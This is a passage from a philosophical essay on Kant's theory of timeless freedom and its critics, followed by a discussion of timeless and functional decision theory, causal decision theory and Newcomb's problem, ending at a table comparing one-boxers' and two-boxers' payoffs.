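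Jane's freedom seems to come and go. She had none before she was born or as a child, couldn't exercise it in the coma, and since 2010 can exercise it only if she takes her medication. We treat her accordingly. For example, a doctor can accept her consent to an operation at some times and not at others. If her freedom is outside time, it is hard to see how treating her this way could be appropriate.

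Jane's weeks of deliberation are a problem too. Freyenhagen's 2008 article on the subject is titled "Reasoning Takes Time". Barbara Herman offers the deflationary reply that all reasoning is timeless in a sense. A contradiction is invalid no matter when anyone notices it, and an argument's correctness doesn't depend on when someone goes through it. Saunders agrees but thinks this misses the point, since Kant held that freedom itself is not in time. Saunders seems right. The soundness of Jane's case against the job doesn't depend on when she considers it, but we hold her responsible for accepting that case and acting on it.

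Henry Allison denies that things in themselves are a separate realm. On his reading, considering Jane as she is in herself means leaving out the conditions under which she appears to us. Freedom is an idea that people have to adopt from the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. But Jane occupied that standpoint in time, for several weeks in 1968. Allison also suggested that the act of reason might itself be in time, but Freyenhagen answered that this abandons Kant's view that time is only a condition of our experience.

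Vilhauer (2010), in *The Scope of Responsibility in Kant's Theory of Free Will*, objects that if the only things that exist are things in time, which we can consider in two ways, then nothing stands outside the chain of natural causes and Kant has no answer to determinism. Allison rejects Kant's claim that human actions are predictable in principle. His reading makes Kant easier to believe by giving up the determinism that Kant was trying to reconcile with freedom.

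In a 2006 article, Pereboom asked whether a timeless will leaves any room for moral change. Kant thought that all human beings have adopted a principle of sometimes putting self-love ahead of the moral law, and have a duty to reform. Reform seems to require a will that is bad first and good later. Kant admitted that he could not explain how such a change is possible, but argued that we must be able to become better because we ought to. In *Bolstering the Keystone*, Aylsworth considers this the best reply available to Kant.

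Appealing to the principle that "ought" implies "can" won't persuade anyone who doubts that a timeless will can change, because they can reply that if nobody can reform her timeless will, nobody has a duty to. Kant might say instead that one timeless choice grounds a person's whole life, including a turn from cruelty to kindness at forty. That is consistent, but it means that only her conduct improves at forty, not her will.

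Some Kantians reply to the case of Jane that freedom is a capacity, which people can have without being able to use it. That deals with the coma but not with 1949, when Jane did not exist and so had no capacities. A better reply might be that her timeless freedom can appear in events only while her brain is working properly, and that the doctor checks for this before accepting her consent. But the doctor could check this by testing Jane's memory and reasoning. The doctor would not need the idea of timeless freedom to decide when to accept her consent, although Kant introduced it to support moral practices of this kind.

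### The limits of knowledge

Kantians can also decline to explain how timeless freedom works. Aylsworth counts more than twenty places in the published works where Kant says that humans cannot comprehend it, and argues that Kant had principled reasons for saying so. On Kant's view, we explain events by bringing them under laws that connect them with other objects of experience. The free self is not an object of experience, and a free act is a first beginning, so nothing comes before it that could explain it. For the same reason, Kant thought we could never understand how the mere thought of duty gives anyone an interest in doing their duty. Aylsworth concludes that critics should stop demanding an account of how a person's timeless character produces her conduct.

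This is a reasonable answer to someone who asks only for the mechanism, but a poor one to Freyenhagen, who suspects that talk of incomprehensibility hides a contradiction. Not knowing how two things fit together is no evidence that they can. The answer also makes the problem with Jane's case worse, as Saunders points out, because if we can know nothing about anyone's freedom, we can't justify treating her differently in 1960 and 1970 by saying that she had become free.

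In 1984 Allen Wood accepted that solving the problem of free will may mean saving as much of common sense as we can, and that we may have to give up the belief that we act in time. In a later book he compared Kant's account of timeless freedom to a fairy tale, since its purpose is to show that freedom and determinism don't contradict each other, and it can do that without being true. Aylsworth worries that this goes too far, because Kant believed that our awareness of the moral law shows that we really are free. The account also has to be consistent itself to show that freedom and determinism are consistent, and Freyenhagen doubts that it is.

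### Saunders's trilemma

Saunders thinks that Kantians have three options, each with a cost:

- They can keep freedom outside time, and struggle to make sense of practices such as asking for consent.
- They can keep transcendental idealism but allow that free wills, and things in themselves generally, are or could be in time. This abandons Kant's view that time is only a form of human perception.
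- They can give up transcendental idealism and hold that free actions occur in the ordinary world, where earlier events do not determine everything.

Saunders is tempted to give up transcendental idealism. Kant moved freedom out of time because he thought that everything in time has a determining cause, but Saunders argues that this problem comes from a certain conception of causality, not from time. If an earlier event can cause a later one without necessitating it, a free action can happen in time like any other action. But whether we are free then depends on empirical facts. Kant could have accepted any scientific discovery about the causes of behaviour, whereas someone who takes this option has to hope that the world is not fully deterministic. Saunders doesn't try to show that it isn't. His reasons for accepting this dependence are Kantian, since he wants to preserve the freedom that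 Kant thought morality required.

Separating time from causality is harder than Saunders suggests. Kant used the examples of the house and the ship to argue that we can't put events in an objective order without treating the later ones as necessary. Saunders finds Kant's arguments for determinism unconvincing, and many philosophers would agree, but the argument about the ship needs a separate reply.

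Vilhauer suggests in a note that it might be easier than it looks to keep transcendental idealism while allowing free wills to be in time. Kant's theory strictly requires only that free selves not be in the particular time that the human mind constructs, because we must represent every event in that time as having a determining cause. For all we know, they exist in some other time where this isn't so. If he is right, Kant could do without atemporal action. But Jane's deliberation took several weeks of *our* time, in 1968. This other time would help explain her deliberation only if its events corresponded to events in ours, and then we would need to know why determinism holds in one and not in the other.

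### Responsibility for the whole past

Kant says that the liar could have refrained from lying, although the past made the lie inevitable. Given determinism, he could have refrained only if the past or the laws of nature had been different. In his 1978 book *Kant*, Walker concluded that a timeless self that freely makes a decision on Thursday afternoon must also have chosen the character that led to it, and the upbringing and other influences that led to the character. Since Kant thought that everything in nature interacts, the self must have chosen the entire history of the world. Walker could then be to blame for the First World War and the Lisbon earthquake of 1755. (Some decision theorists also say that a choice can control the past, for reasons unconnected with Kant.)

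Vilhauer thinks Walker has found a serious problem but misdescribed it. Suppose a passer-by carries a small boy out of a house fire, and the boy grows up and robs someone. His rescuer helped cause the robbery but deserves no blame, because she didn't intend it and couldn't have foreseen it. Walker is presumably in the same position regarding the First World War.

The main problem is that Kant's view may not allow everyone to be responsible for their own actions. Kant held that people are morally responsible only for actions of which they are the first cause. But almost everything I do has other people's actions among its causes. If I can be the first cause of my own actions only by being the first cause of everything that led to them, then I can be responsible for what I do only if my parents were not responsible for what they did.

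Wood had offered two replies to Walker. He suggested that a timeless choice selects a set of possible worlds in which the chooser has a certain moral history, and that she is responsible only for events that had to happen for her to have the character she has. Vilhauer answers that this may excuse me from blame for the crimes of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, but if my choice made those crimes inevitable, it still takes the responsibility away from Amin. Wood also said that since we don't know how timeless choices affect the world, we may suppose that they produce just the events for which we normally hold people responsible. Vilhauer accepts that this is consistent but wants an account of how it could be true.

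A deterministic history depends on both the state of the world at some time and the laws by which one state leads to another. Walker assumed that a timeless choice would have to change the states. In Vilhauer's own account, it changes the laws instead, an approach that Eric Watkins developed independently. Suppose a man's state of mind just before noon on Thursday is of type A, and by a law of his psychology, type A leads to a lie. If he had timelessly adopted a more honest principle, type A would have led to the truth, and the whole world up to noon could still have been exactly the same. He chooses the law only indirectly, by choosing a principle of action, and the law is how that choice appears in time.

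To protect everyone else's responsibility, the law must apply only to him. Vilhauer calls these "limited-instantiation-scope" laws and argues that Kant can allow them. Kant's argument for determinism implies that every event falls under some causal law, but not that every law applies more than once. Even if A happens only once, the law still means that another A would have had the same result.

Vilhauer considers and rejects placing these laws in the brain. Whole brain states may be unique, but they consist of the same kinds of particles as every other animal's, so a law about such particles would apply far beyond one person. Physics could include special laws for the arrangement of particles in one man's brain at one moment, but that would mean inventing new physical forces for the purpose. He therefore places the laws in an immaterial mind, which Kant believed in at the level of appearances.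 The mind has no smaller parts that would be subject to more general laws, and Kant thought it had a force of its own that moves the body. Nobody could discover these laws by experiment, but this raises no special problem because Kant denied on independent grounds that psychology could ever become an experimental science.

This solves the problem about the past, but I doubt that it avoids the difficulty about physics. If the mind moves particles in the man's brain by a non-physical force, those particles move in ways that physical forces don't explain. A physicist with good enough instruments would find the same discrepancy whether we attributed it to a new physical force or to the man's soul. The solution is therefore about as open to empirical refutation as the option that tempts Saunders, which was supposed to be less Kantian.

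It also protects other people less securely than it seems to. A causal law is universal in form, so if someone else were ever in a state of type A, she would have to lie as well. Vilhauer relies on the claim that mental states are too varied for this to happen. That may be true of actual people, but then I avoid determining your actions only because you are never in exactly my state of mind.

The two pictures have different implications for a chooser in Newcomb's problem. On Walker's picture, her timeless choice grounds both her act at noon and the state that the predictor examines at eleven, so the forecast depends on her choice. On Vilhauer's picture, the evidence at eleven can be the same whatever she chooses. If the law that governs her choice applies only once, the predictor can't have learned it from earlier cases. Her act would still be predictable in Kant's sense, since it follows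 from the past and the laws, but a predictor who relied on observed regularities couldn't work it out.

### Whether to believe it

Pereboom grants that Kant's theory is consistent but asks whether anyone could believe it. If the free self and the self in time are the same, that self both is and is not causally determined to perform the same action. If they are two selves, every free action has two sufficient causes, and it is surprising that they always agree, because we would expect free choices to depart from the laws of nature now and then.

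Vilhauer's theory has an advantage here, since it is no surprise that a choice agrees with a law that depends on it. Pereboom considers a different explanation, based on Molina's view that God knows what every possible person would freely choose. God could decide on a set of natural laws and then create only people whose free choices would conform to them. Vilhauer objected to an earlier version of this proposal, arguing that it would make God a sufficient cause of everyone's actions, so that people could cause their own actions only by duplicating God's work. Pereboom himself mentions the worry that there may be no fact about what a merely possible person *would* freely choose, as opposed to what she would probably choose.

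Pereboom also questions the moral reasons for believing in timeless freedom. Kant thought that people can have a duty to act otherwise only if they could have acted otherwise. Pereboom replies that telling people what they ought to do can guide them even if determinism is true, because while they are deliberating they don't know which option the past has settled. And embezzling would still be bad even if the embezzler could not have avoided it.

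Blame and punishment are a harder case. Kant imagined an island society about to dissolve itself, and insisted that its members must first execute a murderer, simply because he deserves it. Pereboom imagines this murderer protesting that natural causes determined what he did. The islanders would have to reply that they have no evidence he was free, but that they can consistently believe he was and need to believe it to punish him. Killing someone on those grounds would be wrong, because seriously harming a person requires a much stronger justification than consistency. Pereboom would have them give up the idea of desert and instead protest against wrongdoing to reform the wrongdoer and protect others, which does not require transcendental freedom.

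Pereboom still finds the general form of Kant's position attractive, and agrees with him that deserving blame would require transcendental freedom. Wood was prepared to give up the temporality of our agency to preserve our standing as moral agents, but if Pereboom is right, the islanders could do the same and still have no justification for the execution.

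## Choice as the output of a computation

Timeless decision theory (TDT) resembles Walker's reading of Kant, on which one undated choice underlies both an act and the evidence for predicting it. TDT has an abstract computation in place of the free will. If a person's brain and a predictor's computer carry out the same computation, its one undated result appears at two different times. According to TDT, the person should decide as if she were determining that result.

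The resemblance to Kant is limited, because nobody has to believe that the computation does anything or that the person acts outside time. Yudkowsky introduces the computation to keep track of what someone doesn't know, and he starts with arithmetic.

### Two calculators

TDT builds on causal diagrams as the computer scientist Judea Pearl formulated them. A causal diagram has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one node to another when the first directly affects the second. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper, and sends one slip to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place, somebody rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The diagram has an arrow from the first roll to each sum, but none between the sums.

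If you learn that the sum in Mongolia is 12, you know that the number on the slip is 6, so you can expect a high sum on Neptune. But if you already know the number on the slip, learning the Mongolian sum gives you no more information about the Neptunian one. The number on the slip "screens off" each sum from the other. Causal diagrams depend on the general rule that once you know a variable's direct causes, you can learn more about it only from its effects.

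The diagrams also distinguish seeing from doing. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but not if you wet it yourself by emptying a bucket over it. Pearl represents the second case by an operation written *do(wet)*, which sets the node to a value and cuts the arrows leading into it, so that effects pass only along the arrows leading out. Causal decision theory (CDT) treats an agent's act in this way.

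In one thought experiment, a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both set to multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and know that they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but a reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think each is equally likely.

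You know all the physical causes of each display, so the general rule implies that the displays are independent. The probability that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168 would then be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, and a ticket that pays $100 if this happens would be worth $25. As Yudkowsky points out, you wouldn't pay ten cents for it, because you know that both calculators will show the same number.

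He therefore adds a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. If you learn the result from one display, or from a pocket calculator at home, you know what the other display will show. The node has to stand for a computation with all its inputs filled in, because a computation like "multiply by 987" gives different results for different inputs.

Some statisticians would object that the product of two numbers isn't random, so it makes no sense to give it a probability. Yudkowsky answers that people sometimes have to act on their ignorance of arithmetic. Suppose a gunman lets you choose whether he will shoot you if the product is 669,186 or shoot you unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. You should choose the first, and the obvious explanation is that you think it carries a risk of about 50 percent, compared with 94 percent for the second.

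Someone who could see every consequence of what she knew would not need the extra node, because she could work out the answer by inspecting the calculators. Yudkowsky claims only that our uncertainty about a computation behaves in some ways like uncertainty about a common cause. He warns against thinking of the node as a nonphysical calculation that makes the displays light up.

### Andy at seven and at eight

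Andy is a mind that runs on a computer, perhaps because someone has copied a human brain into one. He and his surroundings are deterministic, so if you run them twice from the same starting point, he will do the same thing both times. At 7 a.m. he arrives for Newcomb's problem, and the predictor copies him and his surroundings. It runs the copy, plays it a recording saying that the opaque box is already filled or empty, and sees what it chooses. If the copy takes only the opaque box, the predictor puts the million in that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording, which is now true, and makes his choice.

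This keeps the feature of the problem that two-boxers rely on. By 8 the predictor has finished with the box, and nothing the original Andy does can affect its contents. But unless one of the computers malfunctions, the copy and the original must make the same choice, just as the two calculators must give the same answer.

Imagine an observer who has examined Andy's complete state at 7 but can't work out what it will lead to. That state determines both Andy's choice and his copy's, so in an ordinary causal diagram it is a common cause that should screen them off from each other. If the observer thinks it 60 percent likely that Andy will take one box, she should then think it 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 percent, likely that he and his copy will choose differently. That is absurd, because both run the same computation. Knowing the state would make the copy's choice uninformative only to someone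 who could compute the state's consequences. This observer can't, so she can still learn what Andy will do by seeing what the copy does.

The solution is the same as for the calculators. Yudkowsky adds a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's choice at 8. The observer can now give a 60 percent probability both to Andy taking one box and to the million being there, and still be certain that Andy and the copy will make the same choice.

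Andy can use the same diagram to think about himself. Suppose he also starts 60 percent confident that he will take one box. The payoff he expects from each option depends on which node he sets when considering it.

| Node that Andy sets | Expected payoff, one box | Expected payoff, both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| His own act at 8 | $600,000 | $601,000 |
| The output of the computation | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

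The first row is CDT's calculation. Setting the act cuts it off from everything earlier, so the box has a 60 percent chance of being full whichever option Andy considers, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. In the second row, which TDT uses, setting the output to "one box" also makes the copy take one box, so the predictor puts in the million. Andy and his copy therefore both take one box, and Andy gets the million.

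Most predictors would not run an exact copy of Andy, and Yudkowsky argues that they might not need to. The young Gauss, told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, saw that the answer was 5,050 without doing the additions one by one. A predictor might similarly leave out any part of Andy's thinking that makes no difference to his decision. Yudkowsky has never heard anyone mention the colour of the walls when discussing Newcomb's problem, so a predictor could run a million Andys in rooms painted every colour except green, find that 999 out of 1,000 take one box, and be 99.9 percent confident that the real Andy will do the same in his green room.

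For an imperfect predictor, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, because changing the computation would change the prediction but not vice versa. He then attaches a probability of error to the arrow. If the predictor is 99.9 percent accurate, Andy can expect $999,000 from taking one box and $2,000 from taking both. Yudkowsky admits that this approach is somewhat ad hoc, and that causal diagrams are not well suited to showing how one mathematical fact bears on another. The case for TDT is strongest when the predictor runs an exact copy of Andy's computation.

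### The two rules as formulas

The 2010 paper states the rule of TDT in words and postpones a formal version that never arrives. In words, the computation should work out which of its possible outputs goes with the best state of the universe, and then return that output. Yudkowsky does give formulas for the two older theories, and TDT's rule is easy to write in the same style. Let C be the output of the computation, o an outcome and u its utility. TDT then says to choose the option a that maximizes

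Σₒ P(o | do(C = a)) × u(o)

CDT has the agent's physical act in place of C, and evidential decision theory (EDT) has the physical act without the "do". The three theories can agree completely about how good each outcome would be. They disagree only about how probable each outcome is, given an option. (The paper speaks of conditioning on the output of the computation, not of setting it. In Andy's case the two come to the same thing, because no arrow leads into that node.)

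Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set out with explicit formulas for all three of the theories they compare. They give the agent a probability distribution P and, for CDT and FDT, a graph G of what depends on what. Write x for whatever she has observed, V for the utility of the outcome, E for an expected value, and "argmaxₐ" for the option a that makes the expression after it largest. The rules are then

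EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Fₓ = a))

Fₓ is a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for the output of FDT when run on P, G and x. The rule therefore refers to itself, but this isn't circular because an agent can have a variable for a result without knowing the result, as you did with the calculators. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

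A follower of CDT sets a variable for what her body does, while a follower of FDT sets a variable for what a mathematical function returns. In CDT, the observation x is a fact the agent takes into account before comparing the options, whereas in FDT it determines which variable she sets, since the function may return different acts for different observations.

FDT differs most clearly from TDT in how it treats observations, which TDT handles as CDT does. A follower of FDT asks what would be true if the function returned a certain act for this observation, and one possible answer is that she would have observed something else. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy. These differences don't affect the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the chooser sees nothing relevant before she decides.

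FDT also names the relation that TDT's extra node represents. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their example is a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays. What she writes depends causally on the calculator, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the calculator had displayed something else. They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

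A predictor can satisfy this definition without being a copy of the agent, as long as it has an accurate model of how she decides. This approach is tidier than the improvised arrow in the 2010 paper, but it moves the difficulty to constructing the graph. The formula assumes the agent already has a graph showing how a different output would affect everything else, and nobody knows how to derive such a graph from observation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

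"Functional Decision Theory" works through Newcomb's problem with Fiona, an imaginary agent who follows FDT, and a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. Fiona expects $990,000 if her decision function returns "one box" and $11,000 if it returns "both". A follower of EDT would expect the same amounts, but for a different reason. EDT takes account of every correlation between the act and the rest of the world, whereas Fiona ignores those that don't depend on her decision function. The two theories therefore disagree about problems such as the smoking lesion, in which an act is a symptom of a disease and nothing predicts the decision.

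An obvious objection is that Fiona should take both boxes, since she knows FDT recommends taking one and is therefore almost certain that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to consider taking both, she has to imagine her function returning "both", and in that case the box would probably be empty. This reply shows that Fiona is consistent, but it won't satisfy a causal theorist, who thinks she should imagine only her hand moving differently.

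### Determining a future that cannot change

Two-boxers often say that taking one box can't change what is in the other. In the last chapter of *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky agrees and adds that nobody can change the future either.

An egg that is whole at 7 and broken at 8 has changed, because it was in different states at different times. The egg's state at 8 can't change in this way, because there is only one such state. Yudkowsky thinks that when people say they have changed their future, only their forecast has changed. For example, someone who expects to be denied tenure might work harder and, a year later, expect to get it. Her forecast is different, but whether she gets tenure had one answer all along.

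The past is settled too. If you ate cereal this morning, you might have eaten something else, but now you can't change what you ate. We usually still think the choice was yours. Yudkowsky thinks we should treat a settled future in the same way, and say that a decision *determines* an outcome without changing it. A decision can do this even if earlier events determined the decision.

Many people find this hard to accept, because if physics settles what will happen, there seems to be nothing left for them to settle. Yudkowsky replies that this treats the agent as if she stood outside the physical world and competed with it. Her deliberation is part of the physical world, just as the flow of air over a wing is part of what the atoms are doing, so physics settles some things *by way of* her deliberation. Kant would have called this the freedom of a turnspit, and the argument would not change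 his mind. It is meant for people who think determinism makes deciding pointless, and they don't have to share Kant's views about blame.

The tenseless view of time can make the worry worse. Physicists sometimes describe spacetime as a four-dimensional crystal that contains every event. It is natural to picture this as something like a painting. Adding a spot of paint to a painting leaves the rest of the picture as it was, so it can seem that if someone had chosen differently, everything after her choice would still have been the same.

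Yudkowsky says the analogy between spacetime and a painting fails because a painting exists *in* time. A painting that hangs on the wall on Monday is still there, unchanged, on Tuesday. Spacetime doesn't last from one day to the next, because it contains every day. The laws of physics relate later events to earlier ones, so we have no reason to imagine an earlier event being different while the later ones stay the same. For example, if a black hole had swallowed the Solar System in 1933, the Allies would not have won the Second World War.

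He also describes a world in which fatalism would be true. An alien author writes a novel that includes the Second World War and then stages it with living people. If Hitler refuses to play his part, hidden machines alter his mind or give another German dreams of grandeur. In that world the war happens whatever anyone decides. We have no evidence of such machines in our world, and without them the outcome depends on what people decide.

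This is a good answer to fatalism because it shows that decisions can still determine outcomes on the tenseless view, but it does not show that anything earlier than a decision depends on it. Andy's choice at 8 could determine what he carries home without determining what the predictor did before 8. To connect the choice with the contents of the box, Yudkowsky still needs the node for the abstract computation.

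### A number on a piece of paper

Martin Gardner devised a version of Newcomb's problem intended to make one-boxing look obviously foolish. The second box is transparent and contains a piece of paper with a large number on it. The predictor wrote a prime number if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and a composite number otherwise. She wins the million if the number is prime, but she has no way to find out whether it is. Gardner thought it clear that no act of will could turn a composite number into a prime.

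Yudkowsky agrees that nothing can change whether a number is prime, but he says that nothing we do can change our own decisions either. Given exactly what the chooser believes and how she decides, her decision has only one possible value, just as a primality test has only one possible result for a given number. We still say that her decision determines which boxes she takes. So the fact that the prize is fixed is not by itself a reason to deny that her decision determines the prize.

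Gardner's version raises a special problem because the chooser can see the number. She could imagine that this number is composite if she takes both boxes and prime if she takes one. But then she is treating a fact of arithmetic as though it varied with her choice, which is what Gardner found absurd. She could instead imagine that the predictor would have written a different number. That is more sensible, but it means setting aside something she has already seen. FDT allows her to do this, but it is harder to see how TDT can, since a follower of TDT has already updated on the number.

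Yudkowsky doesn't define control, but he treats it as a relation between two parts of the world and notes that it takes more than causing a change. For example, the ground breaks an egg that falls on it but doesn't control the egg. One part of the world can control another even if the whole world is deterministic.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that Fiona is deluded because she acts as though she could control a mathematical function. They reply that followers of CDT are no better off in a deterministic world. Such an agent compares several acts although she can perform only one, just as Fiona compares several outputs although her function can return only one. They argue that if it is a mistake to say that Fiona controls her function, it is also a mistake to say that the CDT agent controls her act.

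This works against critics who think determinism rules out control altogether, but it is less effective against those who think control is a causal relation. A causal theorist can say that her act controls what happens next because it causes it, whereas Fiona doesn't cause a function to return its value. The causal theorist's supposition is also less extreme. If Andy had raised his hand when he in fact kept it still, the past or the laws of nature would have had to be different, but for a function to return a value it doesn't return, mathematics would have to be different.

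### Whether a tenseless world has possibilities

In all of these theories, an agent compares actions she might take, most of which she will never take. It isn't obvious that a tenseless picture of the world can include these possibilities. Ismael (2015), in *On Whether the Atemporal Conception of the World Is Also Amodal*, asks whether removing the flow of time from one's picture of the world means removing possibilities as well. Fatalists often reason that there is only a single history when seen from outside time, so nothing distinguishes what could have happened from what couldn't.

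Ismael accepts this about the view from outside. But she thinks that possibilities reappear, along with the past, present and future, when we describe the world from the point of view of someone inside it. Her model is a robot that the physicist James Hartle described in 2005. The robot builds images of its surroundings from sensor data. It stores the latest image in one register and older images in others, and it uses all of them to work out what to do. Time doesn't flow in the robot's world, but the robot still needs to distinguish what is in front of it now from what it has on record.

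Ismael gives the robot a memory of its own life and the ability to reflect on it. It can then compare how an event looked in advance with how the same event looks in retrospect. Only what the robot knows about the event and what it can do about it have changed. She compares this with words such as "nearby" and "brother". Someone is a brother only in relation to someone else in the family. Similarly, the future is open in relation to an agent who has yet to decide, and the past is beyond that agent's reach. In her view, people who think that possibilities belong to the world as it is in itself make the same mistake as people who think that time itself flows.

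If she is right, agents in a block universe don't need their unchosen options to exist anywhere in spacetime. They construct those options because they have to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a similar view of the situations an agent imagines when comparing acts. They liken these situations to notes on scratch paper, and say that they need not correspond to possible worlds that exist independently of anyone's mind.

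Ismael's account helps TDT and FDT against the charge that a tenseless world leaves nothing to choose between, but it helps CDT equally. She draws the boundary between what is open and what is fixed where causal theorists do, since on her account the future depends on choice and the past does not. A defender of TDT could reply that the boundary lies there only for agents whom nobody has copied. Ismael holds that what is open depends on the agent's situation and not on time alone, and the defender could add that Andy's relation to the contents of the box is not like his relation to yesterday's weather. Her account allows this reply but doesn't establish it. The defender would still have to show that what Andy can know and do at 8 gives him a reason to treat the contents of the box as open.

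### Four arguments for the timeless alternatives

If agents construct their own alternatives, they might construct them in different ways. Yudkowsky concedes that no observation can show which way is correct. An agent sees only the result of the act she performs, and the theories disagree about the acts she doesn't perform. He gives four arguments for constructing the alternatives TDT's way.

His first argument is that an agent who follows TDT can test her predictions by trying something different once, out of curiosity. She expects that if she took both boxes, the opaque one would be empty, and if she tries it, it is. A follower of CDT who knows he will take both boxes expects that taking only the opaque box would get him nothing, but if he tries it, he gets a million dollars.

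The causal theorist can propose his own experiment, which Yudkowsky describes fairly. An outside force unknown to the predictor presses the "one box" button for him, and he gets nothing, as he expected. Each experiment confirms its designer's theory, because the prediction varies with the choice in Yudkowsky's experiment but not in the causal theorist's. TDT correctly answers the question of what happens when people decide differently, but a causal theorist thinks this is the wrong question to ask once the box's contents are fixed. EDT would also pass Yudkowsky's test in Newcomb's problem, so the test doesn't favour TDT in particular.

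A related argument about betting looks more damaging to CDT. Suppose the predictor has filled the box on 63 out of 100 occasions, and a follower of CDT takes that as the probability that it is full now. A third button takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the box is full, returning $500 if it is. He calculates an expected gain of $215 from the bet, so he presses the third button. But the predictor has foreseen that he will take both boxes, so the box is empty and he loses his $100. Yudkowsky concludes that a follower of CDT can choose wisely only if he knows his own decision in advance. This is a real difficulty, but a small one here, because he can easily see that CDT will tell him to take both boxes. He should then think the box almost certainly empty and refuse the bet.

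The second argument is that CDT requires Andy to imagine a contradiction, in which he takes one box while his copy takes both. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 has one answer in Mongolia and another on Neptune. TDT also requires Andy to imagine things that can't happen, since his computation has only one output. But while he is still deciding, he doesn't know which output is impossible.

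But if Andy understands TDT, he can tell almost at once that he will take one box, and from then on the other option looks impossible too. Yudkowsky answers that Andy only has to admit even the tiniest chance that further thought would change his mind. That is a very weak reason to prefer one theory to another. In any case, a causal theorist doesn't have to imagine a contradiction. Two calculators can show different answers if one of them malfunctions, and Andy's finger could slip, which would be surprising but logically possible.

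The third argument is that TDT doesn't treat the agent as a special case. Yudkowsky imagines a causal theorist named Bob who watches a thousand people play Newcomb's problem. Whenever Bob sees someone take only one box, he correctly expects it to contain a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he drops the model that worked a thousand times and reasons as though his choice had no connection with the box's contents, which is a model that has never worked.

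Bob can follow CDT without making the mistake of believing that his choice and the prediction are unconnected. He can agree with every observer that his choice will almost certainly match the prediction, and still hold that this is not what matters when he compares his options. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their own follower of CDT as having accurate beliefs. They criticize the mismatch between those beliefs and the situations he imagines.

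Andy's diagram doesn't settle the matter either. A user can set either the abstract node or the act at 8, as the two rows of the table show. An observer asking what would happen if somebody seized Andy's hand at 8 would set the act. Yudkowsky himself says that people can use these diagrams without adopting TDT. So the third argument gives causal theorists a reason to accept the extra node, but no reason to set it when they choose.

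The last argument is that agents who imagine alternatives as TDT prescribes do better. Since no experiment can show which alternatives are the right ones, Yudkowsky thinks we may as well use those that lead to good results, and followers of TDT get a million dollars in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers usually answer that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this can happen. A predictor could give money to everyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and that would not make alphabetical order a good way to make decisions. But Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who will predictably take one box, for whatever reason.

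Unlike the other three arguments, this one gives Andy a reason to set the abstract node, not just to include it in his diagram. But it compares people who follow TDT with people who follow CDT, and the two groups face boxes with different contents. A two-boxer thinks Andy should compare only what he can get from the boxes in front of him at 8, and on that comparison taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

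## Causal decision theory and the fixed past

A causal theorist can accept nearly everything in Yudkowsky's account of Andy. She agrees that his choice at 8 will match his copy's, and would bet on it at almost any odds, but she denies that this gives him a reason to leave $1,000 behind. On her view, an agent acts at a particular time and can affect only what that act causes. By 8 the contents of the box are already fixed, so Andy's choice cannot affect them.

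Nozick supported this view with a thought experiment that Neal also discusses. The chooser's friend sits behind the boxes and can see into the open back of the opaque one, but he isn't allowed to speak. Whether he sees a million dollars or nothing, he hopes she will take both boxes. She can work this out without hearing from him, so if she takes only one box, she goes against advice she knows a better-informed friend would give her.

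The friend reasons by dominance. This reasoning fails when the act affects which state obtains, as it did for the student who decided not to study. Lewis's dependency hypotheses prevent this mistake because each one already includes what the chooser's acts would bring about. Only two matter here, one with the box full and one with it empty.

Lewis insisted on weighting these hypotheses by the chooser's unconditional credences, or degrees of belief. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time and the chooser finds the two hypotheses equally likely. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she weighted each hypothesis by its probability given the act, she would get $900,000 and $101,000, which are EDT's figures. Lewis thought that choosing by those figures was irrational. He called it "managing the news" (quoted in Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024,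 *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*), since it means acting to get good news about something one can't control.

Her credences may still change while she deliberates. Once she is certain that she will take both boxes, she should think it only 10 percent likely that the opaque box is full, so taking one box is worth $100,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) discusses this effect as "decision dependence", meaning that the value of an option depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose it. In Newcomb's problem, the effect makes her less confident that the opaque box holds the million, but the difference between the options stays at $1,000.

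### Why one-boxers are richer

Imagine 100 people who take one box and 100 who take both, with a predictor who is right about 90 percent of each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 90 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $900,000 |
| Took both | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 90 people get $1,000 | $101,000 |

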